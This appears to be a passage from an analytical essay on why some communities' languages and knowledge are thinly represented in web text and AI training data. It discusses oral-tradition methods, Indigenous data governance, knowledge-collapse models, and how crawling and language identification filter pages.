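The paper describes dividing the languages at the median of each score, which would put half of them on either side. But its table has about 60 percent with high vitality and 39 percent with high digitality, so the boundaries must lie elsewhere. The 27 percent is a share of all languages, although the paper once describes it as a share of those with many speakers. Among languages with high vitality, nearly half are Invisible Giants.

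The name "giants" is also misleading. Khanna and Li write of about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers, but only a few hundred languages have even one million, so most of the "giants" must be far smaller. Individual comparisons are more convincing. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little online, whereas Icelandic has about 320,000 and a large digital presence.

Lack of access explains only part of such gaps, as a rough calculation for Bengali shows. Its 242 million native speakers are about 3 percent of the world's people. At the end of 2024, 47 percent of Bangladeshis used the internet, compared with about three-quarters of people worldwide. If Bengali speakers online published as much in their language as other internet users do in theirs, Bengali would make up nearly 2 percent of the web. Roy and Roy put the actual share below 0.5 percent. The calculation doesn't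 account for internet access among the many speakers in India, but it supports Roy and Roy's view that access isn't the main cause.

Their other headline figure, 67 English tokens for every Bengali token in major training resources, deserves less weight. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two counts come from different collections. The 2 trillion tokens are from Common Corpus, which isn't all in English, and the 30 billion Bengali tokens are from Sangraha, a corpus of Indian languages.

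Collections that people assemble on purpose don't correct the imbalance. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) examined the text datasets on Hugging Face. English made up 57 percent of their volume, which is more than its 42 percent share of Common Crawl pages and over three times its share of the world's speakers. The datasets' labels included 7,934 languages, but only 306 of these had a single-language dataset.

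Collections of text in a well-documented language can still leave out many of its speakers. Persian has a corpus of nearly 73 billion tokens and a collection of almost 20 million blog posts, but Mortazavi and colleagues warn that news, blogs and web pages can dominate such collections while private conversation and regional usage remain scarce. A Persian-speaking shepherd may be as thinly documented as someone whose language has no writing system.

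### Knowledge recorded under one language

The Aeon essay cites a finding that more than 75 percent of 12,495 medicinal uses of plants were unique to one local language. The finding comes from *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, which Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2021. They analysed 3,597 plant species and 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. According to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*, over 86 percent of the unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia was found in endangered languages, compared with 31 percent in New Guinea. Fewer than 5 percent of the plant species were threatened, so in most cases the knowledge of how to use a plant is likely to be lost before the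 plant is.

A use described as "known in only one language" is one that has been recorded in only one language, and concluding that speakers of other languages don't know it is an argument from silence. Suppose that three peoples knew every one of these uses, and that each people's knowledge of a given use had an independent 20 percent chance of reaching the literature. Then 79 percent of the recorded uses would appear under a single people, though none was unique. The 75 percent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit for the uses already on record.

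*The forest of knowledge under global change*, a later paper by the same researchers (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026), compiles 90,536 reports of plant use in the Amazon basin from 700 references, the earliest dating from 1504. Five peoples account for 47 percent of the reports, and Ecuador has almost twice as many as Brazil. Half of the Indigenous groups in Amazonia are missing from the literature. The paper found that 74 percent of uses were each linked to only one culture, but with half the cultures missing, nobody can tell how many of those uses neighbouring peoples share.

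Whether only one people has a use, or others have it too but only one people's use was recorded, makes little difference to what a model can learn. In both cases, most uses depend on the documentation of one people, and if a crawler or a search misses it, no other account can replace it.

Recording a language's words doesn't necessarily preserve the knowledge that went with them. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that students' skill in their indigenous language closely predicted how many birds and plant uses they knew. But *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* found that villagers in southern Italy first stopped gathering wild plants, then forgot the detailed procedures, and kept the names longest. Someone who compiles a dictionary at that late stage will record the name of a plant that nobody remembers how to prepare. A model trained on the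 dictionary could learn the plant's local name but have no evidence that anyone ever used it.

### How religious groups publish

The Amish of North America number roughly 400,000, and most Old Order Amish keep the internet out of their homes. But they write a great deal. *The Budget*, a weekly newspaper from Sugarcreek, Ohio, prints letters from correspondents in Amish and Mennonite settlements about visits, illnesses, harvests and deaths. When the paper planned to put the edition with these letters online in 2006, the correspondents objected, and it stayed print-only. A web search for an Amish funeral custom may therefore be unlikely to find it, while someone who read fifty years of the paper would have a much better chance.

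Many Haredi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) communities also restrict the internet, often allowing filtered access for work. They print many newspapers and sermon pamphlets, and paste posters on neighbourhood walls. Much of what outsiders can easily read about daily life there comes from journalists and from people who have left. Former members have first-hand knowledge, but they aren't a random sample of the community, and those who stayed have less reason to describe their lives to strangers.

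Other religious organisations publish as much as they can. The Jehovah's Witnesses website offers material in more than 1,000 languages, and Bible translators have worked in many languages that have little other published text. Developers use this material. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), for example, presents speech data from Bible recordings in 37 under-represented languages, including roughly 100 hours of Hausa.

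A Bible translation is in a community's language but is not about that community. A model could be trained on the whole Bible in Hausa and learn nothing about marriage among Hausa people, most of whom are Muslim. Measuring coverage by the number of Hausa pages would count those Bible pages as evidence about northern Nigeria.

A large official library can also obscure what a church's members believe, as the surveys on transubstantiation showed. Groups without a central office have the opposite problem of too little published material. An independent Pentecostal congregation whose pastor preaches without notes may leave nothing on the web except its address and service times.

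### Places without a newspaper

The market town's silence was good evidence because the town had a weekly paper. Many rural places have lost theirs. According to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, more than a third of the newspapers the United States had in 2005 have closed, most of them weeklies, and more than 200 counties have no local news outlet.

As a result, a town's distant past can be better documented than its present. Libraries have digitised many old newspapers, but last summer's events, which a weekly would once have covered, may be recorded only in a closed Facebook group. Suppose the market town's paper shut in 2010. For a custom of the 1920s, an empty search still lowers belief from even odds to about 9 percent. For a custom that began in 2015, the detection probability might be only 0.2. With the false-report probability still at 0.02, the ratio is 0.8/0.98,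 or about 0.82, and an empty search leaves belief at 45 percent. A model that treats the town as well documented will be far too confident that a recent custom doesn't exist when a search finds no mention of it.

In small languages, archived news can be present one month and missing the next. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a searchable collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, compares five high-volume languages with five small ones. The small languages had between ten thousand and a million times fewer articles. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in a given language, and in others it found none. If a village holds its main festival in one of the empty months, the archive will have no report of it, however many people came.

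### Accounts by outsiders

When members of a group publish little, more of the writing about them comes from governments, missionaries, scholars and businesses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a large multilingual dataset of web text, comes from state media. The share was 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 6.8 percent in Khmer. Most of these pages came from outlets under government control. The share in Chinese was only 0.2 percent, because there is so much other Chinese text. Differences in crawling and filtering may explain part of the pattern, but a model that learns about Uyghur life from these Uyghur pages would still learn a substantial part of it from state media.

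Public broadcasters supply 6.8 percent of the Māori pages and 6.4 percent of the Scottish Gaelic ones. Although the state funds these broadcasters, their reporters may well belong to the communities they cover.

Translation software produces another kind of outside text. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites research showing that machine-translated text makes up a substantial part of the multilingual web. An automatic translation of an English page about car insurance adds to a language's page count without recording anything about the people who speak it.

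Scholars who describe a community choose what to ask about. The Amazon data contain 33,245 reports of medicinal uses and 12,333 of food uses, a difference that Cámara-Leret and colleagues attribute to researchers' preference for medicinal plants. If the literature mentions no medicinal use of a well-studied plant, that is moderately good evidence that the community didn't use it as medicine. The lack of a reported food use is weaker evidence that people didn't eat the plant, because fewer researchers asked about food. The data also don't separate uses that people still practise from those described only in old books. A model that relies on such literature can therefore deny a use that nobody recorded, or present as current one that died out generations ago.

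### Whether reliance on models reduces new writing

Dennison expects the gaps to grow. Models overproduce the most common answers, those answers spread across the web, and developers train later models on them. A study of US Google users also found that people who read an AI summary are less likely to click through to the pages behind it. Dennison borrows the term "knowledge collapse" from the AI researcher Andrew Peterson, who uses it for a gradual narrowing of the information people can reach and of their awareness that anything else exists. In Peterson's simulation, people choose between learning from the full range of knowledge and using a cheaper AI source that leaves out the extremes. When the AI source was 20 percent cheaper, public beliefs were 2.3 times further from the truth than when it was no cheaper.

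Experimental evidence supports the part of the argument about training. Vanmassenhove describes work on translation systems that tended to render "president" into French as the masculine *président*. After repeated training on the systems' own output, the rare feminine plural *présidentes* vanished. A custom that appears on only one web page is at similar risk of disappearing, although the experiment tested word forms, not beliefs. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not collapse when developers kept the human text and added generated text to it, though this protects only what people have already written.

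A second mechanism is that AI may discourage people from producing knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances. A person who makes the effort to learn gains some of each and adds a little to the shared stock. That addition mostly benefits others, so people ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. An AI agent that gives good personal advice makes effort less worthwhile. Each user is better off at first, but the stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes learning less rewarding.

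An invented example shows how this can produce a tipping point. Suppose a tenth of the current pages in a village's online encyclopedia go out of date each year. Villagers add 15 pages a year while there are at least 100 current pages, but only 3 a year when there are fewer, because a sparse encyclopedia attracts little interest. The total settles at 150 current pages. If an AI assistant reduces contributions by a fifth, to 12 a year, the total settles at 120. If the assistant reduces them by two-fifths, to 9 a year, the total drops below 100 in the eighteenth year. Contributions then fall to fewer than 2 a year, and the total eventually settles at 18.

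In the model, as in the example, collapse is only one possible outcome. It doesn't happen if people's effort responds only weakly to AI advice, or if the advice falls below a certain level of accuracy. In intermediate cases, the outcome depends on the starting point, and a community that starts with a large enough stock of knowledge can sustain it. Better sharing of what people learn makes collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that where learning is "sticky", as in professions with compulsory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. If AI generates some new knowledge, the stock stops falling before it reaches zero.

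*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the prediction made by Acemoglu and his co-authors' model depends on how strongly human effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. The missing measurement is the more serious problem, because they relax that assumption in an extension of the model.

Thinly documented communities are often small and have few ways to pool what members know, which brings them closer to collapse in the model. But the danger in the model comes from *accurate* personal advice, and an assistant with almost no information about a village's soil gives its farmers little reason to stop learning from each other. Farmers who trust the assistant anyway lose this protection, but the model excludes that case by assuming that people weigh the assistant's advice correctly.

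Khanna and Li instead propose a feedback loop driven by poor model performance. Models work poorly in a small language, so its speakers switch to a larger one online, leaving developers even less text to train on in that language. Both mechanisms could operate, in different communities. But Khanna and Li's data cover a single period, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing.

The evidence that people have cut back on public writing comes from places where they used to write a lot. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a finding that public knowledge sharing on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues report that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This pattern suggests that writing should decline less on subjects that models know little about, including most village customs. Nobody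 has shown that AI has reduced the recording of oral traditions, and transcription software may make recording them easier.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, examines what happens when an AI system pools people's beliefs and then influences them in turn. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This favours a model trained on a district's own material over one assistant for everybody, provided the district has material to train on.

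Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the collapse model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort makes one decision about effort and is then replaced. Robbins argues that including older people who live alongside the young would change the results on stability. This is a strong objection for communities that teach by word of mouth, where elders pass on customs whether or not an assistant is available. But it concerns the survival of knowledge, and elders who teach aloud add nothing to the text a model learns from.

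## How oral testimony is recorded, tested and withheld

Someone who wants to know whether the hill villagers buried grain with their dead could go and ask them. The answer would be more useful than further web searches, but it would still need checking, because a villager may have learned the story from her grandmother or from a schoolbook. Historians of Africa faced this problem around 1960, when many African countries became independent and most written sources on their past came from Europeans. *Oral Traditions* (1981) credits the historian Jan Vansina with giving the new field one of its main methods for using spoken sources.

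### How historians test a tradition

Vansina (1980), in *La tradition orale et sa méthodologie*, defines an oral tradition as testimony passed on by word of mouth from one generation to a later one. A woman's description of a funeral she attended is an eyewitness account, while talk about last week's funeral is rumour. Either can become a tradition if later generations repeat it, but Vansina accepts as valid evidence only traditions that go back to an eyewitness.

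The historian therefore tries to reconstruct the chain of people who passed the account on. Scholars of early Islam did this for hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said. As the reports multiplied, the scholars discarded any they couldn't trace, person by person, back to one of the Prophet's companions. They asked whether each person in the chain could have known the report, whether he understood it and whether he had a reason to distort it.

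How much of an oral tradition's original wording can survive depends on its form. Vansina sorts traditions by whether speakers memorize the words and whether the text follows special rules such as metre.

| | Words learned by heart | Words chosen by the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Special rules of form | Poem | Epic |
| Only ordinary grammar | Formula, such as a proverb or a list of kings | Narrative |

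When an oral account has fixed wording, a historian can sometimes compare versions and work back to the original, as editors do with manuscripts. Formulas are less reliable than poems, because someone can add a name to a list without breaking a rhyme or metre. But people seldom compose fixed texts to record history. Most accounts meant as history are narratives, and a narrator can rearrange episodes freely unless the audience insists on accuracy.

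Collecting many versions of a story shows how faithfully people have passed it on. If the versions differ in a consistent direction, Vansina trusts the ones that serve the tellers least, such as a royal chronicle that admits a defeat. Judging the versions takes close knowledge of the society. The Kuba, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, think of migration as a canoe journey from a sacred downstream to an ordinary upstream, so a story that their ancestors came from downstream may describe their cosmology rather than a real journey. Vansina needed 18 years to detect such connections, although, according to *Power of Systematic Doubt in Historical Enquiry*, the Kuba research drew on more than a thousand traditions.

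Agreement between independent sources is the most powerful test. Suppose someone gives the grain custom a 5 percent chance of being real, and a village family would report it with probability 0.5 if it was real and 0.05 if it wasn't. One family's account raises the chance to about 34 percent, and a second, independent account raises it to 84 percent. If the second family is only repeating the first, the chance stays at about 34 percent.

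Physical traces can provide an independent check on oral tradition. Vansina names Koumbi Saleh in Mauritania and Lake Kisale in Congo as sites where archaeology strikingly confirmed tradition. But people also make up stories to explain ruins. If villagers see old walls unlike their own and conclude that the first inhabitants built them, the walls can't confirm the story.

An oral tradition isn't refuted just because it matches nothing in the written sources. Vansina observes that foreigners usually wrote about trade and politics, while oral accounts deal mostly with the community's own affairs and barely mention foreigners, so the two often don't overlap even when they cover the same years. For example, a district officer's notes on land disputes and a grandmother's account of funerals could both be accurate without sharing any facts.

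Oral traditions have gaps too. The royal tradition of the Tio kingdom, on the Congo River, goes back no more than two generations. Elsewhere, keepers of king lists have dropped rulers they came to regard as usurpers, so a king's absence from such a list is weak evidence that he never ruled.

### Franklin's ships

In May 1845 Sir John Franklin left England with two ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, to look for a Northwest Passage through the Arctic. He and 128 men never returned. In 1859 a search party found a note from the expedition on King William Island. The surviving officers had written in April 1848 that the ships had been stuck in ice northwest of the island since September 1846, that Franklin was dead, and that 105 men were leaving the ships to walk south. No known document from the expedition explains what happened next.

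In 1854 the explorer John Rae reported accounts he had collected from Inuit about John Franklin's lost expedition. They described white men who starved and, near the end, ate their dead. Charles Dickens attacked the report in his magazine *Household Words*. He fairly pointed out that Rae's informants had heard the story from other people and that it had passed through an interpreter. But he also wrote that every savage was "covetous, treacherous, and cruel", and suggested that Inuit might have killed the men. In 1997 the anthropologist Anne Keenleyside and her colleagues reported cut marks on 92 bones from the expedition, in a pattern consistent with people removing the flesh. In 2024 researchers used DNA to show that a jawbone with similar marks belonged to James Fitzjames, captain of the *Erebus*.

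The accounts of the ships met less scorn but took longer to check. Inuit told the searcher Leopold McClintock in 1859 that one ship had sunk in deep water and that ice had driven the other ashore. Twenty years later, Puhtoorak told Frederick Schwatka's expedition that he had gone aboard a ship off the Adelaide Peninsula, far south of where the crews had abandoned their ships. He said that he had seen a dead man in a bunk, that people had cut a hole in the ship's side to get in, and that it later sank with its masts still above the water.

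These accounts do well on Vansina's tests. Puhtoorak was an eyewitness, other Inuit independently described a ship in the same region, and none of them had an obvious reason to invent it. The accounts were weaker on the ship's exact location, because informants named different spots and Europeans struggled to match Inuit place names to their charts. Louie Kamookak, an Inuit historian from Gjoa Haven on King William Island, spent decades recording elders' stories and place names. The researcher David Woodman argued in a 1991 book that the nineteenth-century testimony was largely consistent.

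When Parks Canada began a new search in 2008, it chose one area near where the crews had abandoned the ships and another in the south, where the Inuit accounts pointed. In 2014 the team planned to focus on the northern area, but ice kept it out. In the southern area, a helicopter pilot working with archaeologists spotted an iron fitting from a ship on an islet, and the team then used sonar to find the *Erebus* nearby in about 11 metres of water.

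Sammy Kogvik, a hunter from Gjoa Haven, led searchers to the other ship, the *Terror*, in 2016. He told the crew of a research vessel that some years earlier he had seen a large piece of wood sticking out of the sea ice in Terror Bay. He had lost the camera with his photographs of it and had said little about it since. The crew changed course and found the ship there, in about 24 metres of water.

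Kogvik was reporting something he had seen himself, and Puhtoorak's account survived in detail because Schwatka's party wrote it down. The case is therefore better evidence that outsiders undervalued Inuit witnesses than it is that word of mouth alone can preserve a location for 170 years. It is also famous because the witnesses were right, so we can't use it to estimate how often such accounts are accurate.

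### Borrowed names and stretched lists

The historian David Henige spent much of his career studying accounts that fail the test of independence. In *The Problem of Feedback in Oral Tradition* (1973), he examined four chieftaincies on the Fante coast of present-day Ghana and described how people had incorporated printed information into histories they presented as oral. He found this most common in accounts of events more than a century old. When the British ruled through local chiefs, a long and suitable history could help people in disputes over succession and land, so they had good reason to produce one.

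Henige found a clear case in the nearby town of Elmina. European texts mention a ruler named Kwamena Ansa from the early sixteenth century onwards, and he is a local legend in the town today. But the only king lists that include him date from the 1920s and 1930s or later. Henige's explanation is that residents had begun to read European histories to argue their cases in colonial courts. Ansa may well have existed, but it would be a mistake to treat the king lists as independent confirmation of the European texts, because the people who compiled the lists had taken his name from print.

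Such borrowing continued after colonial rule. *Literacy's Feedback on Historical Analysis Revisited* describes people who learned stories of Sunjata, the founder of the Mali Empire, partly in literacy classes and used them to support a land claim. Vansina accepts that the problem is real and expects it to grow as scholars publish more. A villager can now ask an AI assistant about her own village and repeat the answer to a visiting researcher.

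King lists can also make a dynasty seem older than it is. Vansina cites a statistical study that found a generation of rulers usually lasts 26 to 32 years. At that rate, a list that presents twelve kings as an unbroken line of fathers and sons implies a span of 312 to 384 years, but if the twelve were brothers and cousins in six generations, the span is 156 to 192 years. Lists from the Great Lakes region of East Africa contain more father-to-son successions than historians have observed anywhere else in the world, which suggests that someone tidied them. After African writers published histories of the kingdoms of Oyo and Buganda, neighbouring kingdoms lengthened their own lists to match.

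Another historian, W. G. Clarence-Smith, concluded that scholars should leave traditions to anthropologists, because traditions lack firm dates, are selective and belong to the present. Vansina (1978), in *For Oral Tradition (But Not Against Braudel)*, replied that written sources are selective too, and that historians of England haven't abandoned *Beowulf* even though nobody can date it. He thought a historian should be neither gullible nor "hypercritical". His position is better, because Henige found out which traditions were borrowed by comparing them with print case by case, and a historian who had rejected every tradition in advance would not have done so.

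### Getting speech into the record

A historian can conclude only that an oral tradition is fairly probable, but courts and encyclopedias need rules about what people may rely on. Those rules determine which spoken accounts can be cited.

In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of the province. They had no deeds, so they relied on their *adaawk* and *kungax*, the formal histories, songs and ceremonies that tie each house or clan to its territory. When an elder wanted to sing a song that was part of her evidence, the trial judge objected that he had a "tin ear". He admitted much of the oral history but gave it no independent weight, and in 1991 he ruled against the chiefs.

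The Supreme Court of Canada overturned that ruling in 1997. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote that if courts applied the usual rules strictly, they would always undervalue the oral histories of peoples who kept no written records. He said judges must place such evidence on an "equal footing" with historical documents. The court ordered a new trial, which never took place, without deciding whether the histories were true or whether the chiefs held title. In *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001), it added that judges shouldn't give oral evidence more weight than it can reasonably support. Canadian judges therefore have to assess each account on its merits, much as Vansina would.

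Wikipedia's verifiability policy is stricter, requiring that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source, and a separate policy bans original research. An editor who visits the village, interviews an elder about burials and adds her answer to an article breaks both policies.

In 2011 Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, led an experiment with "oral citations". He and volunteers in India and South Africa recorded people explaining everyday things that had little or no printed documentation, including a children's game in Kerala. They put the recordings online and cited them in Wikipedia articles in languages such as Malayalam and Northern Sotho. Some editors objected that this was original research, and the English edition never accepted oral citations as a general practice. Its guidelines do allow recordings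 that a reputable body has broadcast or archived. The elder's account could therefore become citable if a radio station or museum published it, but many villages have neither.

The editors had a point, because one recording proves only that one person said something, and anonymous volunteers have no good way to check whether the speaker learned it from a neighbour or a book. But requiring publication excludes reliable unpublished accounts along with unreliable ones.

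Wikipedia's sourcing rules also affect language models, because developers widely use the site for training, search engines rank it highly, and other websites copy it. If editors delete a sentence about grain in graves because it has no published source, a model can't get that information from the article, its copies or a likely search result. An audio file on the same site doesn't replace the sentence unless someone transcribes it.

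### Recording more speech

Some projects try to fill the gap by asking speakers directly. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) describes a website launched in Catalonia in 2024 to collect translations and recordings in Tamazight, the Berber language, which has more than 40 million speakers across North Africa and abroad. After about 18 months, the site had collected 6,421 translation pairs and 3 hours of speech. More than half of the pairs came from one weekend event. Of the 286 people who registered, only 66 contributed a translation.

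Interviews with organisers and contributors help explain why. Many fluent speakers had never learned to write the language formally. Some wrote it every day in family chats but told the organisers that they "don't write correctly" and wouldn't write it in public. Most of the contributions came from academics, linguists and activists. The organisers noticed that elderly women abroad spoke purer forms of their dialects than younger people did, but a website that asks for written translations is badly suited to these women. Öktem and Boudichat want to accept audio on the same site and to teach people to write with more confidence.

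Translation also limits what the data can contain. The site can supply sentences from existing texts in other languages so that contributors don't have to decide what to write. Their translations should help a model translate, but they contain little about what Tamazight speakers believe, just as a Bible translated into Hausa contains little about Hausa marriages.

Larger efforts record speech directly. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that Google has been funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of audio across all of India's districts. With nearly 800 districts, that is roughly 190 hours each. The project mostly has people describe pictures, so it captures dialects well but records local history only incidentally.

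The project in rural Karnataka, which turns villagers' recordings into searchable text, comes closer to recording what people know, but it still has to handle variation within Kannada. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* notes that the Kannada word for money is *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad, while most training text is in the formal language. If software can't handle local words, a search may return nothing about a custom that a villager described at length. Vansina warns that hasty collecting can also keep other researchers away, because they assume the area has already been studied.

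### Knowledge that people keep back

Some people choose not to share what they know. Vansina quotes a student initiated into a secret tradition, who said that betraying the secret "destroys us". In Rwanda, ritual specialists called *biiru* each knew only part of the royal rituals and had to meet to assemble the whole. The Ashanti royal family kept one account of its origins secret and gave the public another. A collector who recorded the public account would have had a complete answer and no sign of the secret one.

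Secrecy doesn't make an account more accurate. Vansina judges some secret traditions of the Ogboni, a powerful Yoruba society, too distorted to use as evidence of its origins, because they justified a small group's power. He has more confidence in the *biiru*, who memorised practical instructions for a ritual. He expects many secret traditions to disappear before any historian hears them.

Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, says in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* that some Indigenous knowledge is missing from AI models because people intentionally keep it private.

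Other refusals concern control. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) reports the views of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist and speaker of Ayuujk, an Indigenous language of Mexico. She believes that all languages have an equal right to be used everywhere, and that nobody would dispute their place in AI if digital technology were a shared good. She objects to turning languages into vehicles for a capitalist system, and says communities should decide whether they need AI at all. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, adds that reviving a language depends on parents and children speaking it, not on a machine learning it. In May 2026, fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met in Chiapas to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI.

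Indigenous organisations have written such claims into general principles. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026), in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, describe two sets, CARE (Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics) and OCAP (Ownership, Control, Access and Possession). Under both, a community decides what happens to its data. They argue that collecting whatever is openly available online violates these principles, and they want governments to make them binding on AI systems that use Indigenous data.

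International bodies have so far offered discussion and training. On 22 September 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, held a meeting in New York on Indigenous data governance. The proposal was for "data commons". The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines these as shared arrangements through which a community decides how others may access and use its data. A six-month programme will help five or six Indigenous-led projects develop such commons. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that none of this is binding and that a technology company helped to convene the meeting. On 15 October UNESCO held a session on AI and living heritage. AIthropology Lab complained that the session's questions started from existing applications, which left little room to ask whether anyone should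 build them.

Consent and openness are harder to reconcile than official statements suggest. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a coalition that includes Anthropic and Google promises to gather data with consent and to make non-proprietary data open to every builder. But a community that wants a say over each later use of its recordings loses that say once anyone may download them. To keep it, the community would have to treat the recordings as proprietary or withhold them.

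Refusal also has drawbacks. If the villagers withhold their own account, a model will still have the district officer's. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Pollard that poor communities are "shut out" of useful technology. A farmer may care more about having an assistant that understands her than about controlling a dataset. It is also often unclear who may refuse on a community's behalf. A council of elders might withhold a rite that younger members want to record. Aguilar Gil leaves open how to resist commercial uses of a language without becoming so strict that nothing gets done.

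An archive can sometimes show that material has been withheld. Local Contexts, an organisation that works on Indigenous data, provides labels that communities can use to mark material as secret or sacred. A model could infer from such a label that the lack of detail was deliberate. But for some rites, even acknowledging that they exist breaks the secret.

Better recording can therefore make silence more misleading. Suppose a project documents the hill village so thoroughly that a search would find 90 percent of the customs its people are willing to discuss. If the grain custom is one of those, an empty search lowers belief in it from even odds to about 9 percent, as in the town. But suppose there is a 20 percent chance that villagers would treat such a burial custom as secret and never tell a collector. The search then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of finding the custom if it exists, and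 an empty result lowers belief only to about 22 percent. If villagers would certainly keep the custom secret, an empty search is no evidence against it, however many hours of speech the project has recorded.

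## How crawling and filtering select web text

Suppose a schoolteacher in the hill village describes the grain custom on a web page, half in English and half in the local language. Crawling and filtering can still exclude the page at several steps before a model trains on it. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of these steps. The team built an open dataset in more than 1,000 languages from 96 Common Crawl releases, and trained small models to test whether each step helped.

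The companies behind the leading models publish at most a summary of their training data, so the evidence comes from open datasets like this one and from filters that researchers rebuilt from published descriptions. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that even developers who name their procedures rarely explain why they chose them. The results below show what common methods do to a page like the teacher's, but they can't show what happened to any particular page when the training data for Claude or GPT-6 was selected.

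### Crawling, blocking and extraction

No crawler fetches every page, so operators must choose which pages to fetch first. Common Crawl prioritizes domains that many other sites link to, according to the Mozilla Foundation's report on the archive. If only a village association links to a teacher's site, the crawler may reach the site late or never.

A site's owner can also turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, which lists the programs that should keep out. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl has always respected these files, according to *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work for Common Crawl. The paper also reports that owners are increasingly withdrawing permission to use their data, especially for high-quality and heavily used sources. For example, researchers may no longer use JW300, a collection of translated text in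 about 300 languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, audited C4, a widely used English corpus drawn from Common Crawl. It found that between 2023 and 2024 site owners closed off to crawlers about 5 percent of the text overall and 28 percent of the text from the most actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. Someone who sets up a small site through such a service may block these crawlers without having thought about it.

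When newspapers block crawlers, well-documented places lose the most. The market town's reporter, priest and diarist each had a 54 percent chance of leaving a mention that a search would find. Without the newspaper, the detection probability falls from 0.90 to 1 − 0.46², or about 0.79. If the false-report probability stays at 0.02 and a model remembers everything else, its failure to mention the custom would lower belief in the custom from even odds to about 18 percent, compared with 9 percent when the newspaper is included.

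After crawling, a program strips out menus, adverts and code and keeps the main text. If the teacher posted a photograph of a handwritten burial register, only the caption remains. A common set of rules, which the AI company DeepMind devised for its model Gopher, then discards any page under 50 words, so a page with only the caption left would be removed.

### Identifying the language

Next, a program labels each page with a language. GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used, has labels for 1,880 languages, far more than most similar programs. A page in any other language is mislabeled or discarded.

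Small languages with a large relative are especially hard to identify automatically. *CHALIS* (2026) notes that mistaking a smaller language for its more prominent relative is among the most frequent errors in web corpora. It gives the example *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. In *ConLID* (2025), a classifier mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, for 15 different languages.

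Language identification errors can also fill a small language's collection with text in another language. Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 pages in a small language and 10 million in a related, larger one. A program that recognises 90 percent of the small language's pages and mislabels only 0.1 percent of the larger language's pages would collect 900 correct pages and 10,000 wrong ones, so 92 percent of the collection would be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues found some collections that were more than 90 percent contaminated.

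To fix this, they listed words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere. For the roughly one-third of languages with the worst contamination, they dropped pages containing none of these words, unless the web address suggested the page was in that language. In a manual check of three languages, accuracy rose by almost 30 percent in some cases. But the filter could also drop a page that really is in the language if it has unusual spelling or dialect words, and the teacher's page might well have both.

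Developers also require a minimum confidence in a page's language label. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best results with a low threshold of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which still removed almost 65 percent of the pages labelled Swahili.

Language identification programs are less accurate on web pages than published figures suggest. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly native speakers, to label web text in 109 languages, and tested eight programs on it. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses pages in a language or wrongly includes others. On the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 93 on Bible text and 69 on the web text. The two tests cover different sets of languages, and GlotLID learned many languages mainly from the Bible, so part of the gap exists because the Bible test was easy. The web test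 may also be too easy, because existing programs picked the pages that volunteers saw. Some volunteers had few pages to label because the programs had found so little in their language.

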